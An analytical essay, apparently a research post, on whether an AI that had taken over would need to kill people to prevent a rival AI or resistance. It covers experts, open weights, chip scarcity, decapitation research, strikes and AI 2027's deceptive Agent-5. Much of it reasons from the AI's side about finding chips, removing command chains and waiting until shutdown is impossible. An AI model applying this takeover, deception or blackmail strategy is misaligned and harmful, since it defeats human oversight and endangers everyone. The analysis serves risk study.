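Few people know how to improve a frontier model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that "likely only thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the skills to advance research towards superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt this research. A low estimate helps their case, because a halt would be easier to enforce if few people could do the work, but the range is wide enough to be plausible. Even 80,000 people would be only one in 100,000 of the world's population.

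Most of these people probably work for companies. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. An AI with access to company records could easily identify most of the experts.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These rough guesses suggest that losing every leading laboratory in the two countries would not delay the rest of the world for long.

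After a takeover, the delay could be much longer. The estimates measure how far the next group is behind the leaders, when that group already has staff, chips and a working economy and can study what the leaders have published. They don't cover how long complete beginners would need if every group were gone. A developer that caught up with today's frontier might also still be far from building a rival to an AI that had taken over the world.

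The number of experts matters less if a team can be small. Smaller teams would make the threat harder to remove even if nobody else learned the necessary skills. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from the AI company Anthropic in which companies of 100 people use AI to do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Suppose 20,000 people have the skills to build a frontier model. They could form two teams if each needed 10,000 people, but 200 if each needed 100, and losing half of the experts would still leave 100 teams.

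### Methods, code and weights

Papers, textbooks and public code contain much of what a newcomer would need to know, but the newest methods are becoming more secret. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of their largest systems. Only a few companies may therefore know how to build the best models, though the methods for building slightly older ones are much easier to find.

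Weights spread faster than methods because copying a file takes no expertise. Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run it without knowing how it was trained. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 235 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up about 235 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, introduced in 2022, have 640 gigabytes of memory in total and could run the model.

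The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. It had earlier put the average at three months and about 7 points. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models, scored 151.6 when the Chinese company Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier.

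The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers cannot easily prepare for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. But even if Epoch AI's average were only half the true gap, anyone could download an open model within about eight months of the release of its closed equivalent.

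An eight-month lag could still leave a huge difference in ability if the dominant AI came to power during a period of very fast progress. Its human opponents would also have no new releases to download. They would still have every copy already made, including any on hard drives whose owners may have forgotten about them. Someone might have kept an early version of the dominant AI, which would save its opponents the entire cost of training a model of that quality.

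Killing people would not delete any of these files. To remove them, an AI would have to search computers and storage, which it could do whether or not the owners were alive.

### Chips and electricity

Chips are much harder to copy than files. Scher and colleagues say that they are expensive and specialised, that their supply chain is concentrated, and that frontier development needs thousands of them. They estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Making the most advanced chips also requires machines that print extremely fine circuits, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sold those machines in 2025.

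Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary AI infrastructure if existing chips and the industry that makes them were gone. They assume an otherwise normal economy, so survivors of a takeover would probably need longer. But today's factories are built to make enormous numbers of chips cheaply. People who needed only a few thousand, and did not care about the price, might manage with slower and simpler machines.

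Survivors might also use existing chips. To see how far a few would get them, we can compare a small group's hardware with a frontier training run. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, but training rarely uses a chip's full speed. If they averaged 40 percent of that speed, eight H100s would perform about 10^23 operations in a year.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, though it labels the figure speculative. Eight H100s would take about 5,000 years to perform that many operations. To finish in one year, a developer would need 40,000 H100s, which would cost about $1.25 billion at the 2025 price.

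The chips could be spread across many sites. Developers have trained smaller models on computers in several places, connected over the internet, and in principle 5,000 groups with eight chips each could share the work. This would make the hardware harder to find, but the groups would have to exchange data constantly for a year without the dominant AI noticing. Decentralised training also would not reduce the total number of chips needed. It could make up for a lack of large data centres, but survivors would more likely be short of chips.

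Electricity is a smaller obstacle. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 40,000 of them use 28 megawatts, about 1/125,000 of the electricity the world generates. Finishing in three months instead of a year would take 160,000 chips and 112 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment would add to both power figures. That much power in one place is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues list monitoring power consumption as one way to find undeclared chips. Eight H100s use only 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles. A small group could generate that itself, so electricity would limit or expose only a large project.

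### AI systems that do AI research

Survivors would need experts less if AI systems could do the research. Figures that Anthropic published in September 2026 suggest this could happen soon. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company's AI model, Claude, "leads" 26 percent of the research and development for its next models. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

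Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that goes from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL4 or the level below, AL3, where AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and none was at AL5. The AL4 share had been under 1 percent in February, according to Mint, while The Business Times gives 1 percent in March.

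The rise is striking even though Anthropic rated its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages. But AI's share of the work is a poor measure of how much the remaining people matter. If they choose the questions and notice when a result is wrong, the project might stall without them, even if AI does nearly everything else. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

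An independent experiment gives a better idea of what AI agents can do without experts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in credit for the model, further credit for chips, and web access. The researchers who wrote those papers, having spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

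The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the human authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to those in the original papers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both used less than half of their credit for the model.

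Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not limited to one model. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The same paper lists experiments in which agents did very well at narrower tasks that a computer can score. For example, agents beat human experts at making small language models train efficiently. A computer can check whether a training run reaches a given standard with fewer operations, so survivors with a good open-weight model might get small efficiency improvements without any experts. They could not yet expect the model to invent a fundamentally better method.

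This matters because survivors would be short of chips. Much of the work of rebuilding a 2025 model from published methods is engineering, which agents can already do well, but it would take thousands of chips. Finding a method that needed only a few would probably take the kind of research the agents failed at. An open-weight model could still teach people and write their code. It would preserve some of the experts' skill, perhaps including some tacit knowledge, after the experts were gone.

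### When could eight chips be enough?

Scher and colleagues, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), say that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a group's hardware falls short by a factor of *G*, and methods become *e* times more efficient each year, the gap closes in log(*G*) / log(*e*) years. For eight H100s with one year to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, *G* is 5,000. With *e* = 3, it would take about 7.8 years before eight chips could do the equivalent of that run in a year.

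The table also shows what would happen if efficiency improved by a factor of 6 or 16 a year. Those rates are assumptions, chosen because AI systems that did research might speed up progress. The last row is based on an assumed improvement of only 20 percent a year, which might be closer to what a few isolated survivors could achieve.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to close the gap for a run of 5 × 10^26 | Years to close the gap for a run of 5.8 × 10^24 | Chips still working out of eight when the larger gap closes |
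|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 3.1 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| 6 times | 4.8 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 times | 7.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 1.2 times | 47 | 22 | 0.06 |

The smaller figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147.4, although Moonshot used about 86 times fewer operations than xAI. The models were released only six months apart, so general gains in training efficiency of roughly threefold a year cannot explain the difference. xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, the estimate for Grok 4 may be wrong, or Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models. In any case, reaching that level of ability does not require 5 × 10^26 operations.

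However, neither model could overthrow a dominant AI, and nobody knows how many operations a real rival would take. At a gain of three times a year, each tenfold increase in operations adds about 2.1 years, so eight chips could do a run 1,000 times larger than Grok 4's after about 14 years.

All these times hold only if efficiency keeps improving, and a takeover would probably end most of the improvement. Recent gains came from a large industry whose researchers ran huge numbers of experiments on the newest chips. If that industry disappeared and nobody continued its work, efficiency would stop improving and eight chips would still need 5,000 years.

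Even then, survivors might occasionally make a large advance. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues equate this to about two years of ordinary progress. A few people with a good idea could in principle make another advance of that size, but closing a 5,000-fold gap would take more than four of them.

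Chips also wear out, so the last column of the table uses an invented failure rate of 10 percent a year. If efficiency tripled every year, about half the chips would still work when the gap closed, and losing the rest would delay the group by less than a year. If efficiency rose by 20 percent a year, all eight chips would almost certainly fail decades before the gap closed.

Wear also limits how much computation a group could do by running its chips for longer. If a chip lasts ten years on average, eight H100s will perform about 10^24 operations before they all fail, which is one five-hundredth of the Grok 4 run. Without better methods, a group would need about 4,000 chips to finish that run before the chips wore out. Chips might last longer if people used them gently or stored them, though they can't train a model while in storage.

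A small group of survivors could therefore become dangerous within a decade if the research industry somehow continued without them, but might never become dangerous if it ended. A dominant AI might keep making progress, but it would have no reason to publish its methods.

### Byrnes's case for a much cheaper method

This reasoning assumes that future AI will resemble today's. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that it will not. He does not expect large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and Grok, to ever reach superintelligence. He expects someone to discover a different and far more efficient learning method with a fairly simple core, and guesses that this is probably 5 to 25 years away.

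His main evidence is the human brain. The brain's learning method has to be simple enough for our rather small genome to specify, yet people with essentially the same brain design have invented farming, computers and rockets. He thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, which he regards as a largely uniform learning system. Nobody yet knows how this system works, so at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

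Based on his view of what the brain computes, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train an AI of human ability from scratch. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

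Scher and colleagues think roughly tens of thousands of people can advance frontier research today. If Byrnes is right, that many people could do so without a large company or data centre, and many more could join them by learning a fairly simple method. The threat to a dominant AI would start out somewhat concentrated and become diffuse as the idea spread. It would resemble Bostrom's imagined "easy nukes", except that people would still need some skill and a good graphics chip.

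Commenters on the post objected to both the method and the date. One pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still has not found a core algorithm for intelligence, and saw no compelling reason to expect a breakthrough in the next five or ten years. Another noted that researchers have tried several alternatives that matched the transformer but did not substantially beat it. This could mean that most gains come from more computing power, although someone replied that it could also mean all these designs share the same weakness.

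There is also reason to expect warning before anyone trained a superintelligence on a single chip. Early versions of a new method are usually inefficient, so the first people to make it work would probably use a large cluster of chips. They might have a very powerful AI a year or more before a hobbyist could build one. In that case, the first dominant AI would probably come from a large project and have time to prepare for small projects.

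One commenter compared the cost of training an AI with the computation in a human life, which gives some support for a low hardware requirement. A brain may perform roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. That much computation would cost about $200,000 in 2025 and perhaps $30,000 in 2030, and eight H100s could do it in about three years. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, a small group would already have almost enough hardware. The brain is evidence that such learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to reproducing it.

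If researchers had published the method before the takeover, anyone with a surviving copy and a graphics chip might be able to use it. Otherwise, survivors would have to discover it with little equipment while a far more capable AI watched them. The dominant AI might also discover the method first and use it on vastly more chips.

### How proposals for a halt divide the controls

People who want to stop superintelligence face much the same practical problem as a dominant AI that wants no rival. Both have to make sure that nobody builds a very powerful AI. Scher and colleagues mention preventing competition as a possible motive for AIs to deliberately cause human extinction. They propose a way for governments to prevent the same kind of development without killing anyone.

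An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium based on a limit on computing power and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher set out separate research questions about protecting weights and algorithmic secrets and about other ways to control AI. They warned that training might not always need many thousands of chips.

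Later that year, Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement that would restrict both chips and research. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility.

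Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so their owner could pass the lower limit in about 18 days but would need five years to pass the upper one. That seems safe only if methods stay the same. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could do five years' work in about seven months.

This is why the agreement would also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept improving, and doubt that anyone could monitor them all. A sudden advance or a different method could have the same effect with less warning. The coalition would check on researchers through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers, which would be possible partly because there are so few researchers.

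The controls on people are much milder than the controls on chips. Researchers would have to stop certain work and answer questions about it, but they would remain free to do other things. Governments can stop experts from training a model by controlling the equipment they would need, without removing the experts.

A dominant AI would find some of this easier because it would face no rival governments and could keep every advanced chip for itself. Scher and colleagues want to preserve useful AI and respect people's rights. The governments involved would also not trust one another, and Scher and colleagues expect some countries to refuse to join or to cheat.

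The AI would also have harder tasks than the governments. The agreement would last until people could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades, whereas an AI might want to be safe for millions of years. It could expect far less cooperation from the public than the governments. It would also have to control its own chips without depending too much on human workers who might turn against it.

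### What each input would mean for survivors

The people who can advance frontier AI are a concentrated group today. Removing them would set back any attempt to build a rival AI, but nobody knows by how much. Open-weight models already do much of the engineering, and newcomers could learn the rest over time. As AI systems improve, more people will probably be able to contribute, since someone with modest training and a capable model could do what now takes an expert. If an AI took over in the late 2020s, killing the experts would therefore protect it less than it would have in 2023.

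Most of the knowledge needed to build frontier AI is already widespread. Methods and weights less than a year behind the frontier exist in so many copies that the death of any group would not erase them. A few companies hold the newest secrets, and an AI built by one of them would probably have those secrets already. It could keep them from spreading by controlling the company's computers.

Hardware is the scarcest input. As long as training a powerful AI takes thousands of advanced chips, an AI that controlled the chips and the factories that make them would face little danger from experts, and even less from anyone else. It could prevent a rival without killing anyone, but it would need to be confident that it had found nearly all the chips.

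Byrnes's method would remove this protection, since gaming chips far outnumber AI chips and are in homes all over the world. But the danger would still shrink if nobody could replace the chips. If 100 million suitable chips survived a takeover and 10 percent of those remaining failed each year, a million would be left after about 44 years and only one after about 175. Even a threat from almost anyone would end when the last machines stopped working, unless survivors rebuilt a chip industry, which would be difficult to hide.

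## Whether officials, armies or ordinary people could resist a dominant AI

People might be able to resist a dominant AI using only what they already have, such as weapons or jobs they could refuse to do, whereas building a rival AI would take chips that survivors might not have. If weapons were the main danger to the AI, the threat would come from governments and armed forces, but if the main danger were refusal to work, it would come from everyone whose work the AI needed, which might be nearly everyone.

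### Officials and soldiers

The threat of resistance is arguably concentrated in governments and armed forces. Nine governments control all the world's nuclear weapons. Armed forces hold nearly all the other heavy weapons, and their active members make up well under 1 percent of the world's population. Governments can also order a utility to cut off a data centre, and they have the authority and communications to make many people act at once. Almost all of these officials and soldiers are on a payroll, so an AI with access to government records could identify them.

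Killing soldiers would protect a dominant AI only if nobody could take their place, and soldiers are much easier to replace than weapons designers. The United States Army grew from fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939 to about eight million in 1945, and nearly all the new ones had been civilians. Most healthy adults could fight, and mainly lack weapons and somebody to organise them.

If an AI seized the weapons and the factories that make them, soldiers would be little more dangerous than anyone else. But it would have to find most of the weapons. When the United States disbanded Iraq's army in 2003, the country was still full of arms, and some of the dismissed officers joined the insurgency.

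Leaders may be harder to replace than soldiers. If an army or a resistance movement fell apart without its leaders, the threat to the AI would be concentrated in very few people. Political scientists have tested whether armed groups fall apart when they lose their leaders, and they disagree.

### What happens when armed groups lose their leaders

In *When Heads Roll* (2009), Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which a government killed or arrested a leading member of a terrorist group. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she counted a case as a success if the group was then inactive for two years, and only 17 percent succeeded. Small groups, young groups and groups with an ideology such as Marxism were the most likely to collapse. Jordan suggests that older and larger groups survive because they have offices, ranks and rules of succession,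 and that religious groups can draw on support from their communities.

Jordan also compared groups whose leaders had been removed with groups that had never lost a leader this way. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70 percent of the second set collapsed, a higher rate than in the first. Jordan concluded that removing a leader often prolongs a group's life.

That comparison may understate how well the tactic works. A group that falls apart in its first year gives the government little time to catch its leader, so it will usually be counted among the groups that never lost one. Governments may also try hardest to catch the leaders of groups they cannot defeat by other means. Either pattern would make the groups that lost leaders look more durable, even if the loss had weakened them.

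Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing successful attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders with failed ones. He found 118 attempts in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, 46 of which succeeded. Luck often decides the outcome. In 1916 an American team poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it and became only slightly ill. If luck explains most of the difference between success and failure, the groups whose leaders escaped show roughly what would have happened to the others if their leaders had escaped too.

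Campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and governments were 32 points more likely to win. Violence also fell in most versions of the analysis. Failed attempts had no clear effect of their own, so Johnston found little sign that they backfired. The successful and failed attempts were similar in most of the ways he checked, although the successful ones tended to be in more populous countries.

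Bryan Price studied 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 in an article published alongside Johnston's. He found that groups that lost their top leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end than groups that did not.

Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, reviewed both studies and gave several reasons why Johnston's results differ from hers. Johnston studied insurgent groups, which may or may not attack civilians, while most research on terrorism includes only groups that do. He considered only top leaders, whose loss may hurt a group most. His data stop in 2003, and many groups that lost leaders after that date carried on. She also objected that a group whose leader escaped one attempt may have lost leaders in others, so it is a poor substitute for a group that never lost any.

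The studies also disagree about how a group's age changes the effect of removing its leader. Johnston found that the effect might be larger in campaigns more than ten years old. Jordan and Price both found that it was much smaller once a group was over twenty, and Jordan suspects that Johnston would have found this too if he had divided the older groups more finely.

Johnston, Price and Jordan disagree about whether losing a leader hastens a group's end, but in all three studies most groups outlasted the leader for at least a while. A campaign in Johnston's data had about a 9 percent chance of ending in any one year. He estimates that removing the leader adds about 28 percentage points compared with a year in which nobody tried to, which would bring the chance to roughly 37 percent and leave more than 60 percent of the insurgencies still fighting when the year ended. In Price's data, about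 30 percent of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years, and Jordan's figure was 17 percent.

National armies are far larger and more bureaucratic than any terrorist group, and most are older. If Jordan's explanation is right, they should be among the hardest organisations to disable by killing their leaders. They also train deputies to take over, whereas Poland and Burundi had no such plan for replacing their elites. Johnston quotes another political scientist, Robert Pape, who concluded that targeting leaders "has never been effective" in coercing an enemy in a war between states.

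However, the governments in these studies usually removed one leader at a time and then had to keep fighting the rest of the group. An AI could perhaps cut off a whole chain of command in a day. The army would eventually find new generals, but they could do little if the AI had already taken the army's weapons. The danger from armed forces therefore comes more from weapons and organisations than from particular people, and it would be greatest before the AI had full control of either.

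### Refusing to work

Ordinary people have brought down many rulers without weapons. Erica Chenoweth, who had studied revolutions and civil wars, still believed in 2006 that only violence achieved major political change. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), she and Maria Stephan tested that belief with data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. They found that the nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent.

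In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) begin their explanation with who takes part. An armed campaign usually has the active support of relatively few people, and it gives the government an excuse to strike back. A peaceful one can attract far more people, and is more likely to neutralise the security forces and persuade the ruler's supporters to change sides. Their 2011 book of the same title adds that mass support helps to separate a regime from its main sources of power.

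A ruler's power comes largely from other people. A ruler needs soldiers who will shoot, clerks who will collect taxes and engineers who will keep the electricity running. These people can hurt the ruler by refusing to work, and they don't have to be leaders or know anything unusual to do so. Arresting the organisers of a strike might end it, but arresting all the strikers would leave the ruler without the workers it wanted back. This threat is diffuse, and it needs no latent capability because people are already able to stop working.

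The gap between the success rates of 53 and 26 percent may exaggerate the advantage of nonviolence. People may protest peacefully where a government is already weak or reluctant to shoot, and take up arms where protest looks hopeless. The data also include only major campaigns, so protests that the police broke up in the first week are missing. But even if nonviolence had no advantage, unarmed populations in the data still defeated armed rulers dozens of times.

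Winning over soldiers and officials would be less effective against a dominant AI than against a human government. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd may have relatives in it, or may expect to live under the next government. The AI's copies would have no relatives in the crowd and would probably share its goals. If the AI ruled through machines, protesters would have few soldiers or officials to win over. They could still refuse to work, but this would give them power only as long as the AI needed their labor.

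### Whether an AI would need human workers

Present AI systems depend completely on human workers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* that an AI that killed everyone today would destroy what keeps it running. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) The post responds to a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that humans could lose in this way without the AI winning.

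Data centres run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Their chips last about five to seven years, and replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in history. Each step depends on a few firms in different parts of the world. Engineers at these firms learn much of their work through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found that work hard to copy.

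MacKenzie and Spinardi described this kind of tacit knowledge in weapons laboratories. If it is as important in chip manufacture as AI Impacts believes, the engineers' deaths would make it much harder for survivors to build a rival AI, but also harder for the dominant AI to replace its own chips.

AI Impacts considers four objections:

- The AI might work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts replies that it could not be confident of this without trying, so it would be staking its future on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but most people have such hands and still find a skilled trade hard to learn.
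- The AI might practise first. AI Impacts thinks that people would notice an AI running its own chip factory or power grid much more easily than they would notice that it was lying about its goals.
- The AI might enslave or persuade the workers it needed. It would then have to win over everyone with the relevant skills, all around the world, which seems harder than persuading a small group of its own choosing.
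- The AI might not care about its own survival. In that case it probably has no long-term goals, and it would also have less reason to seize power or kill everyone in the first place.

One commenter on the post complained that AI Impacts had not tried to think about the problem from the AI's side, and said that someone who really wanted to solve it would have noticed obvious ways to reduce each difficulty. Another pointed out that an AI able to kill everybody in an instant would presumably have made itself independent of people first. Others suggested that it might find simpler ways to make chips, or that automated factories might give it years to learn the remaining skills.

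Several of these replies accept that the AI would need people for some time. The commenter who most doubted that engineers know anything an AI could not recover still expected that the fastest and cheapest way for the AI to become self-sufficient would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations.

The reply about practising first works only before a takeover. An AI that already held all the power would not have to hide a chip factory. It could test robots on one trade after another while people did the rest of the work, and start again whenever something failed. AI Impacts therefore has a good argument against an AI killing everyone as its first step, but a much weaker one against it doing so twenty years later.

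The argument also assumes that the AI would know it depended on human workers. One commenter imagined a cruder system that seized much of the world's computing power and communications while playing the part of an evil AI. When it needed maintenance, nobody would be available to do it. The system's dependence on workers would not protect anyone, because it would recognise that dependence too late.

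### How the leverage would shrink

At first, nearly everyone would have some leverage over the AI. A power station needs operators and the operators need food, so the AI would depend indirectly even on a dairy farmer who could never build a rival AI. But one farmer or operator stopping work would hardly matter, so a strike would have to be large, and people would have to organise it while the AI could read their messages and might control their food supply.

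Some workers could also hurt the AI much faster than others. If everyone who runs the power grid walked out, data centres could start to lose power within days. A strike by chip makers would take years to do similar damage. If the AI's chips lasted six years on average and failed at a steady rate, about 85 percent would still be working a year after the last delivery, and about 43 percent after five years. The AI could use that time to train replacements.

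Suppose a dominant AI depends on 100 trades with 100,000 workers each, needs all of them to run, and automates five trades a year. At the start, ten million people would work in trades that could stop the AI by striking. After ten years, five million would. After nineteen years, only five trades and 500,000 people would be left, but a strike in any one of those trades would still stop the AI. After twenty years, nobody could hurt it by striking.

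Real trades would not disappear so neatly, and an AI could store spare parts to outlast a strike. But the general pattern is plausible, because a system with many essential parts remains vulnerable until every part is secure. The threat from strikes would at first be spread across many workers, then be limited to those in the trades hardest to automate, and then vanish. The threat from rebuilding would tend to start with a few people and spread as more learned the skills.

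Dependence on human workers would also give the AI a reason to keep the most dangerous ones alive. In the nineteenth year of the example, the 500,000 people who could still stop the system would be the ones whose deaths would damage it most, because killing them all would stop it too. The AI could instead pay them, watch them, or punish a few strikers to frighten the rest, as human rulers have often done.

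Once machines could do all the work, the AI would no longer need to keep people alive as workers, and it would have no reason to kill them over strikes. If it then killed everybody, it would have to be for some other reason, such as fearing a rival or wanting the land.

### Whether AIs could outnumber people

With enough copies, an AI could stop depending on most people long before it had replaced all of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that even AIs no more capable than humans could overpower civilisation because there could be so many of them. He set aside whether they would want to.

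His calculation depends on how much more computation it takes to train an AI than to run it. Using figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that developers would build the first human-level AI around 2036 with 10^30 operations, and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developers could use it to run some 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

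Karnofsky expected the number of AIs to rise into the billions as they earned money, rented more hardware and found ways to run more copies on the same chips. He answered the objection that AIs have no bodies by saying they could recruit human allies and operate robots remotely. He also did not think a balance of power among companies and governments would help if AIs everywhere coordinated.

The number of copies depends heavily on the size of the training run. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 was 5 × 10^26 operations, 2,000 times fewer than Karnofsky assumed. Dividing that by the operations needed to run one copy for a year gives about 160,000 copies, which is comparable to a large company's workforce and far smaller than a rival civilisation. But developers own far more chips than they use in one training run, so they could run more copies, and they could run more still if each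 copy took fewer operations.

Three hundred million digital workers could write software and plan campaigns, but they could not repair a power line without robots or people. If human allies did the physical work, the AI would still depend on them. Karnofsky explains how a population of AIs might replace office workers, scientists and generals quite early. Electricians and miners might keep their leverage longer, until there were enough robots to do their jobs.

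In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare humanity facing a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus (2025) objects in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that intelligence is not the same as power. Even a superintelligence might take a long time to invent and build new weapons, and it would face billions of humans and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents.

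Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, so the agents might work together and exclude humans. Kraus thinks developers might align the agents well enough to prevent this, even if they could not align every one perfectly. If he is right, people would have their best chance of resisting while many AIs were still on their side. Those AIs would make a takeover less likely, but they would offer little help once one AI had defeated or absorbed the others.

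### Survivors who pose no threat

People can be very hard to exterminate and still not be dangerous. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a team that studied whether an AI could kill every human. They began with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer reports that they came to think it possible but extremely difficult. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

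Dispersal would help people survive but make resistance harder. If the 800,000 were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor, and a country of 60 million would have 6,000. They would have no working army and could not quickly assemble one. A strike would not work either, because an AI that had survived the loss of everyone else would not need their work. John Clark Levin may be right that people facing extermination would fight desperately, but scattered survivors would still lack the means to do so.

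The survivors would also struggle to build a rival AI. If as many as 80,000 people now have the skills to advance frontier AI, the same catastrophe would leave about eight of them. Even that estimate may be too high, since the people most likely to survive would live in remote places, where few AI researchers work. Survivors might find chips and files in abandoned buildings, but most would spend their time looking for food.

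A population of 800,000 growing by 1 percent a year would also need more than 900 years to return to eight billion. People might rebuild some industry well before then, with perhaps a few million living close together, but that would still take many generations.

The foragers' descendants might eventually become dangerous, but the AI would have centuries to notice them building an industry. It could deal with almost any threat from them later, so hunting down every forager in the first year would make it little safer.

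## Estimates of deaths after an AI takeover, 2025 to 2026

Several writers have described or estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. An AI might kill people because it feared them, or for reasons that would apply equally to people who could never harm it. The share of deaths a writer attributes to fear shows how dangerous that writer thinks humans would be to an AI, and sometimes which humans.

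### The ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, has two endings, and humanity dies in one of them. In that ending, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find signs that their AI is working against them, but the company keeps racing a Chinese competitor. The AI designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for its designer, which includes gaining power and eliminating potential threats.

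In AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup by December 2027, but it waits because people could still shut it down. A footnote says humans still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, so they might stop the AI permanently or delay it for a long time. The people who could stop it are easy to identify: the company's leaders, the officials who oversee it, and the governments that own the weapons. Agent-5 wins them over with excellent advice and traded favours, and perhaps blackmails an especially stubborn official. AI 2027 mentions no killing at this stage.

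The only rival AI that matters is Chinese. The two AIs make a deal, and in 2029 both countries replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' goals. By then everyone knows the AIs could overpower humanity, and most people would not resist.

In mid-2030, after about three months of building factories and solar panels around people, Consensus-1 finds them "too much of an impediment" and kills almost everyone. It does this only once humans can no longer stop it.

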